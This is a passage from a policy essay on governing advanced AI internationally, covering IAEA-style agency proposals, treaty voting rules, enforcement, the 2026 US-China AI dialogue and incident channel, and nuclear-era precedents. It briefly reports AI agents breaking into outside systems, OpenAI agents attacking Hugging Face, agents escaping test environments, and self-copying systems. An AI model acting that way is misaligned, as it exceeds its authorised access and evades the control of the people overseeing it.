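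Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. AI companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, every frontier model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Altman called the plan "thoughtful" and had himself called for a US-led international group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

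Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concludes that the three men basically agree on outside testing and on the United States setting the terms for a body with international reach. However, Amodei wants a legal power to block models now, while Hassabis would start with voluntary participation.

Both plans depart from the usual IAEA model because their bodies would check companies rather than what governments declare. Chief executives also have an obvious interest in rules that their own government writes with their advice. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* asks why China, which had called the month before for a global AI organisation open to every country, would heed an American body. Access to the American market is a weak incentive for a Chinese company that sells mainly at home, and no incentive for a secret military project.

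The plans are still relevant to a treaty because they would give the US government the legal power over its companies that it needs to make a credible promise of restraint. The companies also want more than an American regulator could deliver. Tim Fist says in Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* that all three leading US companies now want the option of a global slowdown or pause.

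### Who would belong, and who would vote?

India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA although they never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. An AI agency could therefore start even if some countries refused to join, but it would achieve little without the United States and China.

Wasil and colleagues find that international bodies often reserve seats for the countries most advanced in a technology, and they suggest doing the same for AI. How the body makes decisions may matter more than who has a seat. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, requires consensus for every decision. Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the control lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it.

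The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests show how much a voting rule can affect inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council (31 members) vote to stop it, so it proceeds if 11 members decline to vote against it. The nuclear test ban requires 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour, so 22 can prevent an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

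A government that expects to be outvoted will prefer the test ban treaty's rule. China would worry about an agency full of American allies, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. But if either China or the United States could block an inspection by gathering enough allies, an AI agency would give the other very little reassurance. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule looks better for AI, though it guarantees less than it seems to, since no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

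### What members would gain

Paul Scharre suggested in 2023 that countries could get easier access to powerful AI models in return for accepting controls on chips, licences for data centres and monitoring of large training runs. Under his proposal, a country could use a model for scientific discovery but not to make biological weapons. The arrangement is similar to the NPT's exchange of peaceful nuclear technology for inspections.

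Robichaud doubted that AI would need such an arrangement. Many countries need help to get nuclear power because it takes a lot of capital and expertise, whereas AI companies are eager to sell to everyone. This objection was strong in 2023 but is weaker now that the US government has intervened in the release of frontier models. In 2026 it temporarily banned exports of two Anthropic models, and Anthropic and OpenAI delayed wide releases under pressure from the administration. This seems to have surprised other governments, and the European Union discussed access with Washington. A country whose supply has been interrupted might value guaranteed access.

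Access to a model is also easier to withdraw than a reactor, because an AI company can close an account in minutes. That would help to enforce an agreement, but it would also make members dependent on the supplier's goodwill, and some would prefer a slightly worse model that they could download and keep. Scharre's offer therefore becomes less valuable as free models improve. China, America's main rival, has its own models and would hardly accept inspectors in exchange for American ones, so this bargain could bring in middle-sized countries but not China.

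Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments could withhold enough to make the bargain work. They call the nuclear regime essentially an export cartel, and a cartel fails if outsiders can get the product elsewhere. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because the world has one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. Those nine are countries with bombs, not suppliers of uranium, so the two counts aren't comparable. But his point that chipmaking is concentrated is right as long as Chinese factories lag behind.

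### What triggers a duty, and who can change the rules?

Nuclear safeguards apply when a country has certain material, which inspectors can weigh. The AI proposals use either compute or test results as the trigger. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so a compute threshold can require a licence or inspection before training begins. Hassabis would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores. Scores measure dangerous capabilities more directly than compute does, but nobody knows them until the model exists, and by then someone could already have stolen it or used it inside the company. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to controlling releases than to stopping dangerous training.

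In a study from the 2026 Uppsala workshop on arms control, Josephine Schwab compares triggers across treaties and asks whether nuclear agreements follow a distinct design and whether that design could carry over to AI. She considers only agreements on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons made since 1963 and signed by the United States, Russia or China. This is a sensible way to study what great powers will accept, but it leaves out naval and other conventional arms control, so the comparison can't show whether nuclear triggers differ from those of arms control in general. She also describes AI development as centred on states, although private companies lead the industry.

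Whatever the trigger, someone will have to update it, and nuclear agreements have been slow to change. IAEA members voted in 1999 to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but too few have ratified the change for it to take effect. The Additional Protocol took six years to write after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Hassabis wants to revise his tests every quarter at first, and a treaty that needed ratification for each change could not keep to that schedule.

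Governments could write the purpose of an AI agreement into the treaty and let a technical body set the numerical limits. But a lower compute limit could shut down one country's projects and leave another's unaffected, so setting the limits would be a political decision, and the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto. If a veto kept the old limit in place, better training methods would gradually make the treaty useless. The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless both countries agreed to keep it, so that a deadlock would make the rules stricter. That would fit MIRI's aims, but a government that wanted to keep developing AI would be unlikely to sign such a treaty.

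The agency would also need people who understand the latest models. Hassabis expects testing to cost a lot, mostly for staff and computing, and wants industry to pay most of it. Regulators who depend on an industry's money may go easy on it, so he wants independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests that companies have not seen. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving an AI agency constructive research to do as well, citing the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's view that a purely policing job would attract the wrong people.

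### How would a treaty reach private companies?

States that sign a treaty can pass its duties on to companies through national law. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up a national authority and write the ban into its own law, so a chemical company answers to its government, which answers to the other members. The IAEA similarly relies on records of nuclear material that reactor operators keep under national rules.

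Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries on how well they regulate AI, and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. International bodies already audit how well governments oversee aviation. Certifying countries would need fewer international inspectors than checking every developer directly, and governments would find it less intrusive. But the proposal assumes that governments want to control their companies. If a government is running the dangerous project itself, or protecting the company that runs it, a certificate from its own regulator can't be trusted, and outside inspectors would have to see the data centre.

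### Who would enforce it?

Wasil and colleagues compare five security agreements and find that none has reliable enforcement of its own.

| Agreement | Who checks | How members decide | A violation and the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The agency's inspectors | Votes by a 35-seat Board | Iran's secret work led to sanctions and a deal, which the US later left |
| START treaties | The two parties | Consensus in a joint commission | Russia stopped inspections, and the US revoked its inspectors' visas |
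| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from its own organisation, the OPCW | Mostly two-thirds votes by a 41-seat council | Syria used chemical weapons and lost some rights |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Nobody | Consensus | Russia obstructed updates and stayed in |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Consultation | The Soviet Union hid a vast programme until defectors revealed it |

The comparison strongly supports having inspectors. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention had no formal way to look for it. Even now the convention's support office has three full-time staff. Five hand-picked cases can't show how much inspectors help in general, but a programme of that size would have been much harder to hide from a body with the right to visit laboratories.

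Wasil uses the same research to warn against expecting too much of an IAEA for AI. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but the organisation opened no formal investigation and called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated".

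The Security Council veto would be a worse problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. Under the NPT, the Council's five permanent members are the states allowed to have nuclear weapons, so the Council mostly has to deal with violations by others. In AI, the two countries that most need restraining, the United States and China, both have vetoes, so the Council could never punish either of them. An agency could still establish the facts, but each country would have to respond to the other's violations itself, as under the START treaties. The IAEA is therefore a poor model for enforcing limits on these two countries, but a better one for agreements that keep dangerous AI from spreading to others.

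The usual procedure is also slow. After finding Iran in violation in 2025, the IAEA's Board took 454 days to report it to the Council, long enough for a developer to complete five 90-day training runs. Brundage notes that the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb to leave time for negotiation, whereas the equivalent warning in AI might conceivably be hours or less. He also expects a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors could follow the ten largest data centres quite easily but might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could eventually help.

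Writing while Israel was bombing Iran, Brundage pointed out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, but good evidence had not prevented a war. He still considers an IAEA for AI necessary for some purposes, because rivals who can see that everyone follows basic safety rules have less reason to cut corners. Wasil's own reply to the enforcement problem is that an AI agreement need not be permanent. If its purpose is to give a joint laboratory time to learn how to control advanced AI, then 10, 30 or 50 years of imperfect compliance might be enough. That depends on how serious the violations are, because one successful secret project could defeat the purpose.

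Members that control the chip supply could also punish a violation without asking the Security Council, by stopping deliveries. They could do this within days, faster than most sanctions. The threat would work well against a country that imports its chips, but less well against China, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China and has little more to withhold.

### Haves and have-nots

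Hatz reports the criticism that proposals built on a club of advanced states would divide the world over AI, as the NPT does over nuclear weapons, or deepen the existing divide. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly objects that Amodei's approach relies on a closed group of states and leaves universal membership for later, although a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten everyone. The paper warns that a system that excludes much of the world will lack verification and legitimacy.

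The objection about legitimacy is the stronger of the two. Most of the chips are in a few countries, so a small group of countries could verify a large share of the world's AI training, at least until developers moved their chips elsewhere. But countries outside the group would have had no say in rules that affect their economies. They would also be giving up more than most NPT members did, because a country can have a modern economy without nuclear weapons but might fall behind in nearly every industry if it renounced advanced AI.

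Defenders of a two-tier bargain can answer that most countries accepted the NPT anyway, partly because their neighbours renounced the bomb too. An AI agreement could also avoid the NPT's most resented feature, the 1967 cut-off that permanently closes the upper tier. Hassabis would let any organisation become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model. That is fairer, but it rewards the kind of spread that a nonproliferation treaty is supposed to stop. Under a ban on superintelligence for everyone, the leading states would renounce it too, which would avoid the two tiers without rewarding proliferation. Those states would still keep their lead in the AI that remained legal.

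### Is it too soon?

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Ian Stewart objects that researchers had not established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He argues that states act together against a danger only after they agree on what it is and that it is real. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises his other concerns, which are that private companies dominate AI and that inspectors can't safeguard something intangible.

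Recent events have weakened his argument. Hassabis called the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model a "warning shot", and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Governments can now point to particular dangers, and Brundage notes that almost nobody wants AI to go out of control or make biological weapons easy to build. Agreement on those dangers could support common safety standards, but a halt to frontier development would also require agreement that AI could cause human extinction.

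Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, said in 2023 that major treaties tend to follow tragedies, and that those who want controls on AI are asking whether the world can "skip that step". The IAEA's history gives some support to that hope. Its founders did not wait to agree on a complete inspection system, and Robichaud observes that nuclear controls "started off really weak" and improved. But the founders had seen Hiroshima, and the early agency required little of the superpowers. Trager knows of no case in which major powers limited a technology that they thought was vital to their security and for which they had no military substitute. An AI agency that began with shared testing methods and incident reports could avoid the major powers' resistance for a time, but would face it as soon as it tried to limit the leading countries' best models.

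### The bodies that already exist

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI policy. These bodies resemble the first of Ho and colleagues' four institutions and could help with the lack of agreement that worries Stewart. Neither can inspect a data centre or set binding rules.

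China wants a global AI organisation, while Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) finds that the United States may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global governance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore recommends preparing for an agreement without creating an agency first. It wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. National AI institutes would build the technical skills together. The think tank cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. If governments later wanted an agency, the institutes could supply it with methods and trained staff, much as national laboratories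 help the IAEA develop its instruments.

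## What can be done without a verified treaty?

Rival governments can lower the risk of war without counting each other's weapons or admitting inspectors. They can set up a crisis line, show restraint first and invite the other side to follow, or show a rival how to prevent accidents. Campaigners can also make a technology so disreputable that leaders hesitate to use it. All of these have nuclear precedents, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a version of the crisis line for AI.

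### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, US officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that each side could translate a message carefully and think before answering.

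The United States used the hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), an online journal on strategy. On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes were flying. Soviet ships nearby could see where the planes went, so Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone.

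The hotline has lasted because it costs little and doesn't require either side to give up weapons it wants. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange notifications, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. But a hotline is useless if one side doesn't answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

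The link also can't deliver a warning before the sender knows what has happened. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. A security company had publicly blamed Russian hackers in June, but the US government did not formally blame Russia until October, and Russia denied involvement.

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's ships, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and to meet every year to review them.

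The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspectors because the crews of the ships involved could see a violation as it happened. Naval officers ran the annual meetings with little publicity, which helped the agreement survive periods when relations were otherwise poor. By the US Navy's count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s, though the agreement may not explain all of the decline. The agreement couldn't stop a government from ordering a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

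The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) made an early case for similar measures on military AI, based on all countries' shared interest in preventing accidental war. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed such rules for autonomous ships and aircraft. These rules should be workable because a drone that comes too close to a ship is easy to see and often easy to identify, unlike an AI agent inside a computer network.

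### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries would hold their next exchange by November and set up a communication channel for incidents. China's announcement a day later was almost identical but called the talks an "AI Dialogue"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

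The important details are missing. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. The Chinese wording is no clearer. It is also unclear what notice each government would give the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the November talks should settle what makes a risk "major", which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

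Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade talks and held a first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The two armed forces may get a separate arrangement, as China's foreign ministry announced that the governments would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

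On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the incident channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious events, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

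Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as speaking first of "any military decisions" and later in the same interview of "major" actions and operations. The second wording might exclude a single drone strike, which the first would cover.

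No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although Biden and Xi had put their 2024 promise on nuclear weapons in writing. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, relayed by The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to keep AI always under human control but did not mention a specific military rule. The meeting therefore produced a shared principle and little that either government could hold the other to. The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

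### Confidence-building, not arms control

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and reduce secrecy. They are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they have no verification or enforcement. They could still help prevent a war that neither side wants. The article mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Officials who can question the other side have one more way to check such a report.

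According to the article, confidence-building measures also create expectations about normal behaviour, and a departure from these can serve as a warning. The measures are unlikely to deter a government that intends to attack, but if one side has reported every serious AI incident for two years and then stops, the other has reason to suspect that something has changed.

Such measures don't need approval from the US Congress, which is one reason Lawfare gives for their return now that treaties are hard to conclude. Their informality also makes them easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. An earlier US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities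 of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from past US–China talks that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. They propose a standing body that would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air. China cancelled the meetings under that agreement in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Even a regular and narrow dialogue can therefore stop when relations are bad, which is when a crisis is most likely. The AI dialogue is also part of trade talks, which a tariff dispute could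 interrupt.

Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by people outside government, such as criminals who use AI to attack power grids or develop a biological weapon. This seems a sensible place to start because neither government would have to admit fault. But this approach would leave out the more awkward case in which one country's company loses control of its AI agents and they break into the other country's systems.

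### Would a warning come in time?

AI agents can work unnoticed for days from rented servers in a third country, whereas satellites can spot a ballistic missile within minutes and its path shows where it came from. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. If the target had been a Chinese power company, American officials could have sincerely but wrongly denied any American role for a week.

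Governments may not believe even correct information. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

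An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on evidence. Suppose that officials in Beijing think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. An innocent American government would always call it an accident, and a guilty one would do so 80 percent of the time. Hearing the claim should raise Beijing's estimate that it was an accident only from 50 percent to about 56 percent:

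0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

Now suppose the Americans also send computer logs, which an innocent government could produce 80 percent of the time and an attacker could fake 10 percent of the time. The claim and the logs together raise the estimate to about 91 percent:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

For an AI hotline to be useful, companies would therefore have to keep detailed records of what their agents do and report a loss of control to their own government within hours. Each end of the line would also need engineers who could interpret the other side's records. The agents' owner could announce in advance when it would shut them down, so that the victim could check that the attack stopped at that time. This would prove that the owner could stop the agents, but not that the attack was unintended, since a deliberate attacker could do the same.

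The channel would help most if the owner knew about a problem before the rival noticed it, for example after a company discovered that someone had stolen a dangerous model. It would help least with a fast intrusion into military warning systems during a crisis. The most honest reply then might be that nobody knows yet, which could still be worth sending if it persuaded the other side to wait.

### The initiatives of 1991

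Governments can also make unilateral cuts and invite a rival to match them. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons (artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles). It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. Together the two sides took thousands of weapons out of service without a treaty.

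Both had strong reasons to act quickly. The attempted coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and tactical weapons were the most widely scattered part of it. Negotiators would have needed years to work out how to count small warheads. The weapons had also become much less useful, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and American shells fired from Germany would have landed on countries that were no longer enemies.

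The lack of verification made the initiatives fast, but it also made it hard to know whether they were working. Russia still has a large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. In 2020 the US State Department concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its promises, but the two governments had never agreed on declarations or inspections that could settle the matter. The American withdrawals made sense even if Russia cheated, because the United States had little use for the weapons it gave up.

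Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* recommends that the US and China urgently reassure each other, as the Cold War superpowers did, through both trust-building diplomacy and concrete steps that make each side less insecure. For example, a government could promise never to use AI agents against a rival's nuclear command system and ask for the same promise in return.

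The 1991 precedent is weaker for restraint on the most capable models, because both governments want them. AI restraint is also easier to reverse, since a country can switch a model back on the same day, whereas replacing a destroyed warhead takes time and a working factory. A pause in training is a better signal while it lasts, because the side that pauses loses time, but a rival would need some of the monitoring methods proposed for a treaty to confirm it.

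### Sharing safety methods with a rival

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether the United States helped rivals to secure their nuclear weapons depended on the complexity of the technology as well as on political will. A government can pass on a simple safety idea in a speech or a document. Sharing a complex system requires much more trust between the two countries' scientists, because it depends on practical know-how that engineers acquire by working together.

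The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. The Kennedy administration began fitting these locks to American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea publicly, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. He did not explain how to build the lock. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls, though it is hard to tell how much his disclosure influenced them.

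Closer cooperation began in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists worked together to measure each other's nuclear tests. The contacts they made helped their laboratories work on protecting Russian nuclear material in the 1990s. Similar contacts with Chinese laboratories began in the same decade but ended after a US congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing weapon designs. The United States did not share its weapon locks with China or, after 2001, with Pakistan, though it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their arsenal.

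Critics of sharing also argued that better locks might make a rival more willing to spread its weapons out or keep them ready to fire. This concern is reasonable for a country that stores its warheads unassembled, but less convincing for one that already keeps missiles on alert, as the Soviet Union did.

Ding's distinction applies to Bessent's plan to exchange methods for testing AI models. Each side could send the other a one-page warning about a weakness that let agents escape a test environment. Teaching a rival how to build a reliable test, or how to train a model that behaves safely, would require long contact between competing engineers. AI safety methods can also reveal more than a warhead lock does, because a company that explains how it tests for hacking ability may help a rival improve that ability. The exchange is therefore likely to last longest if it begins with known failures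 and leaves out the latest training methods.

### How the norm against nuclear use grew

In a Gallup poll in August 1945, about 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. There was no settled rule against using the new weapon. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald traces how such a rule developed over the following decades through public protest, diplomacy and leaders' revulsion.

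When Harry Truman said in November 1950 that using the bomb in Korea was under consideration, allies were so alarmed that the British prime minister flew to Washington. In March 1953 Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed in private that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. The norm against using them was evidently already strong enough to frustrate both men. A year later, fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them, which strengthened the campaign against testing. Each further war fought without nuclear weapons, including those the United States lost, made using them harder to justify.

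Other scholars give more credit to fear of retaliation and the bomb's limited military usefulness. Tannenwald's strongest evidence comes from cases such as Korea and Vietnam, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons, though American leaders also had to consider Soviet and Chinese reactions. Public opinion looks less dependable. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, almost 60 percent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to spare 20,000 American soldiers.

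The norm's great advantage has been that everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon. Small nuclear weapons overlap in power with large conventional ones, but the line between using none and using one is clear, and no government has crossed it since Nagasaki. A single use could do the norm lasting damage if it brought a quick victory. The norm applies to use, not possession, which is why ICAN's campaign to stigmatise the weapons themselves has been so much harder.

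### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Campaigners hope to create a similar stigma around some kinds of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did some employees of leading AI companies. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours should never be allowed. Possible examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission.

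A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people who rarely agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban and an urgent pause in advanced AI development, VOA reported. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence but did not call for a ban.

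The US government is the most powerful opponent. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he has also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Outside government, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI action plan, dismissed the superintelligence statement as too vague to turn into policy.

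Ball's objection is serious. Companies improve models in small steps, and researchers disagree about which step would produce superintelligence. Someone would also have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it. Narrower red lines, such as a rule that no AI may launch a nuclear weapon, avoid some of this difficulty because they prohibit a specific act. Outsiders would still struggle to check compliance before a violation occurred.

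One advantage of acting early is that no army or industry yet depends on superintelligence. In 1995, before any army had widely used laser weapons designed to blind people, governments banned them. But those lasers offered little advantage over other weapons, whereas the companies pursuing superintelligence expect it to be enormously valuable. A norm could also begin among scientists. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Andrew Yao and two other leaders of China's AI safety institute have voiced concern about the deadly potential of superhuman AI. They may give Chinese officials reasons for caution, as Soviet scientists gave their own officials over missile defence, but they do not decide policy.

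Secrecy would be the greatest threat to such a norm. The stigma attached to biological weapons did not stop the Soviet Union's hidden programme. Private AI companies are more exposed to public disapproval than a secret state laboratory, because they need researchers who can work elsewhere and customers who can refuse to buy.
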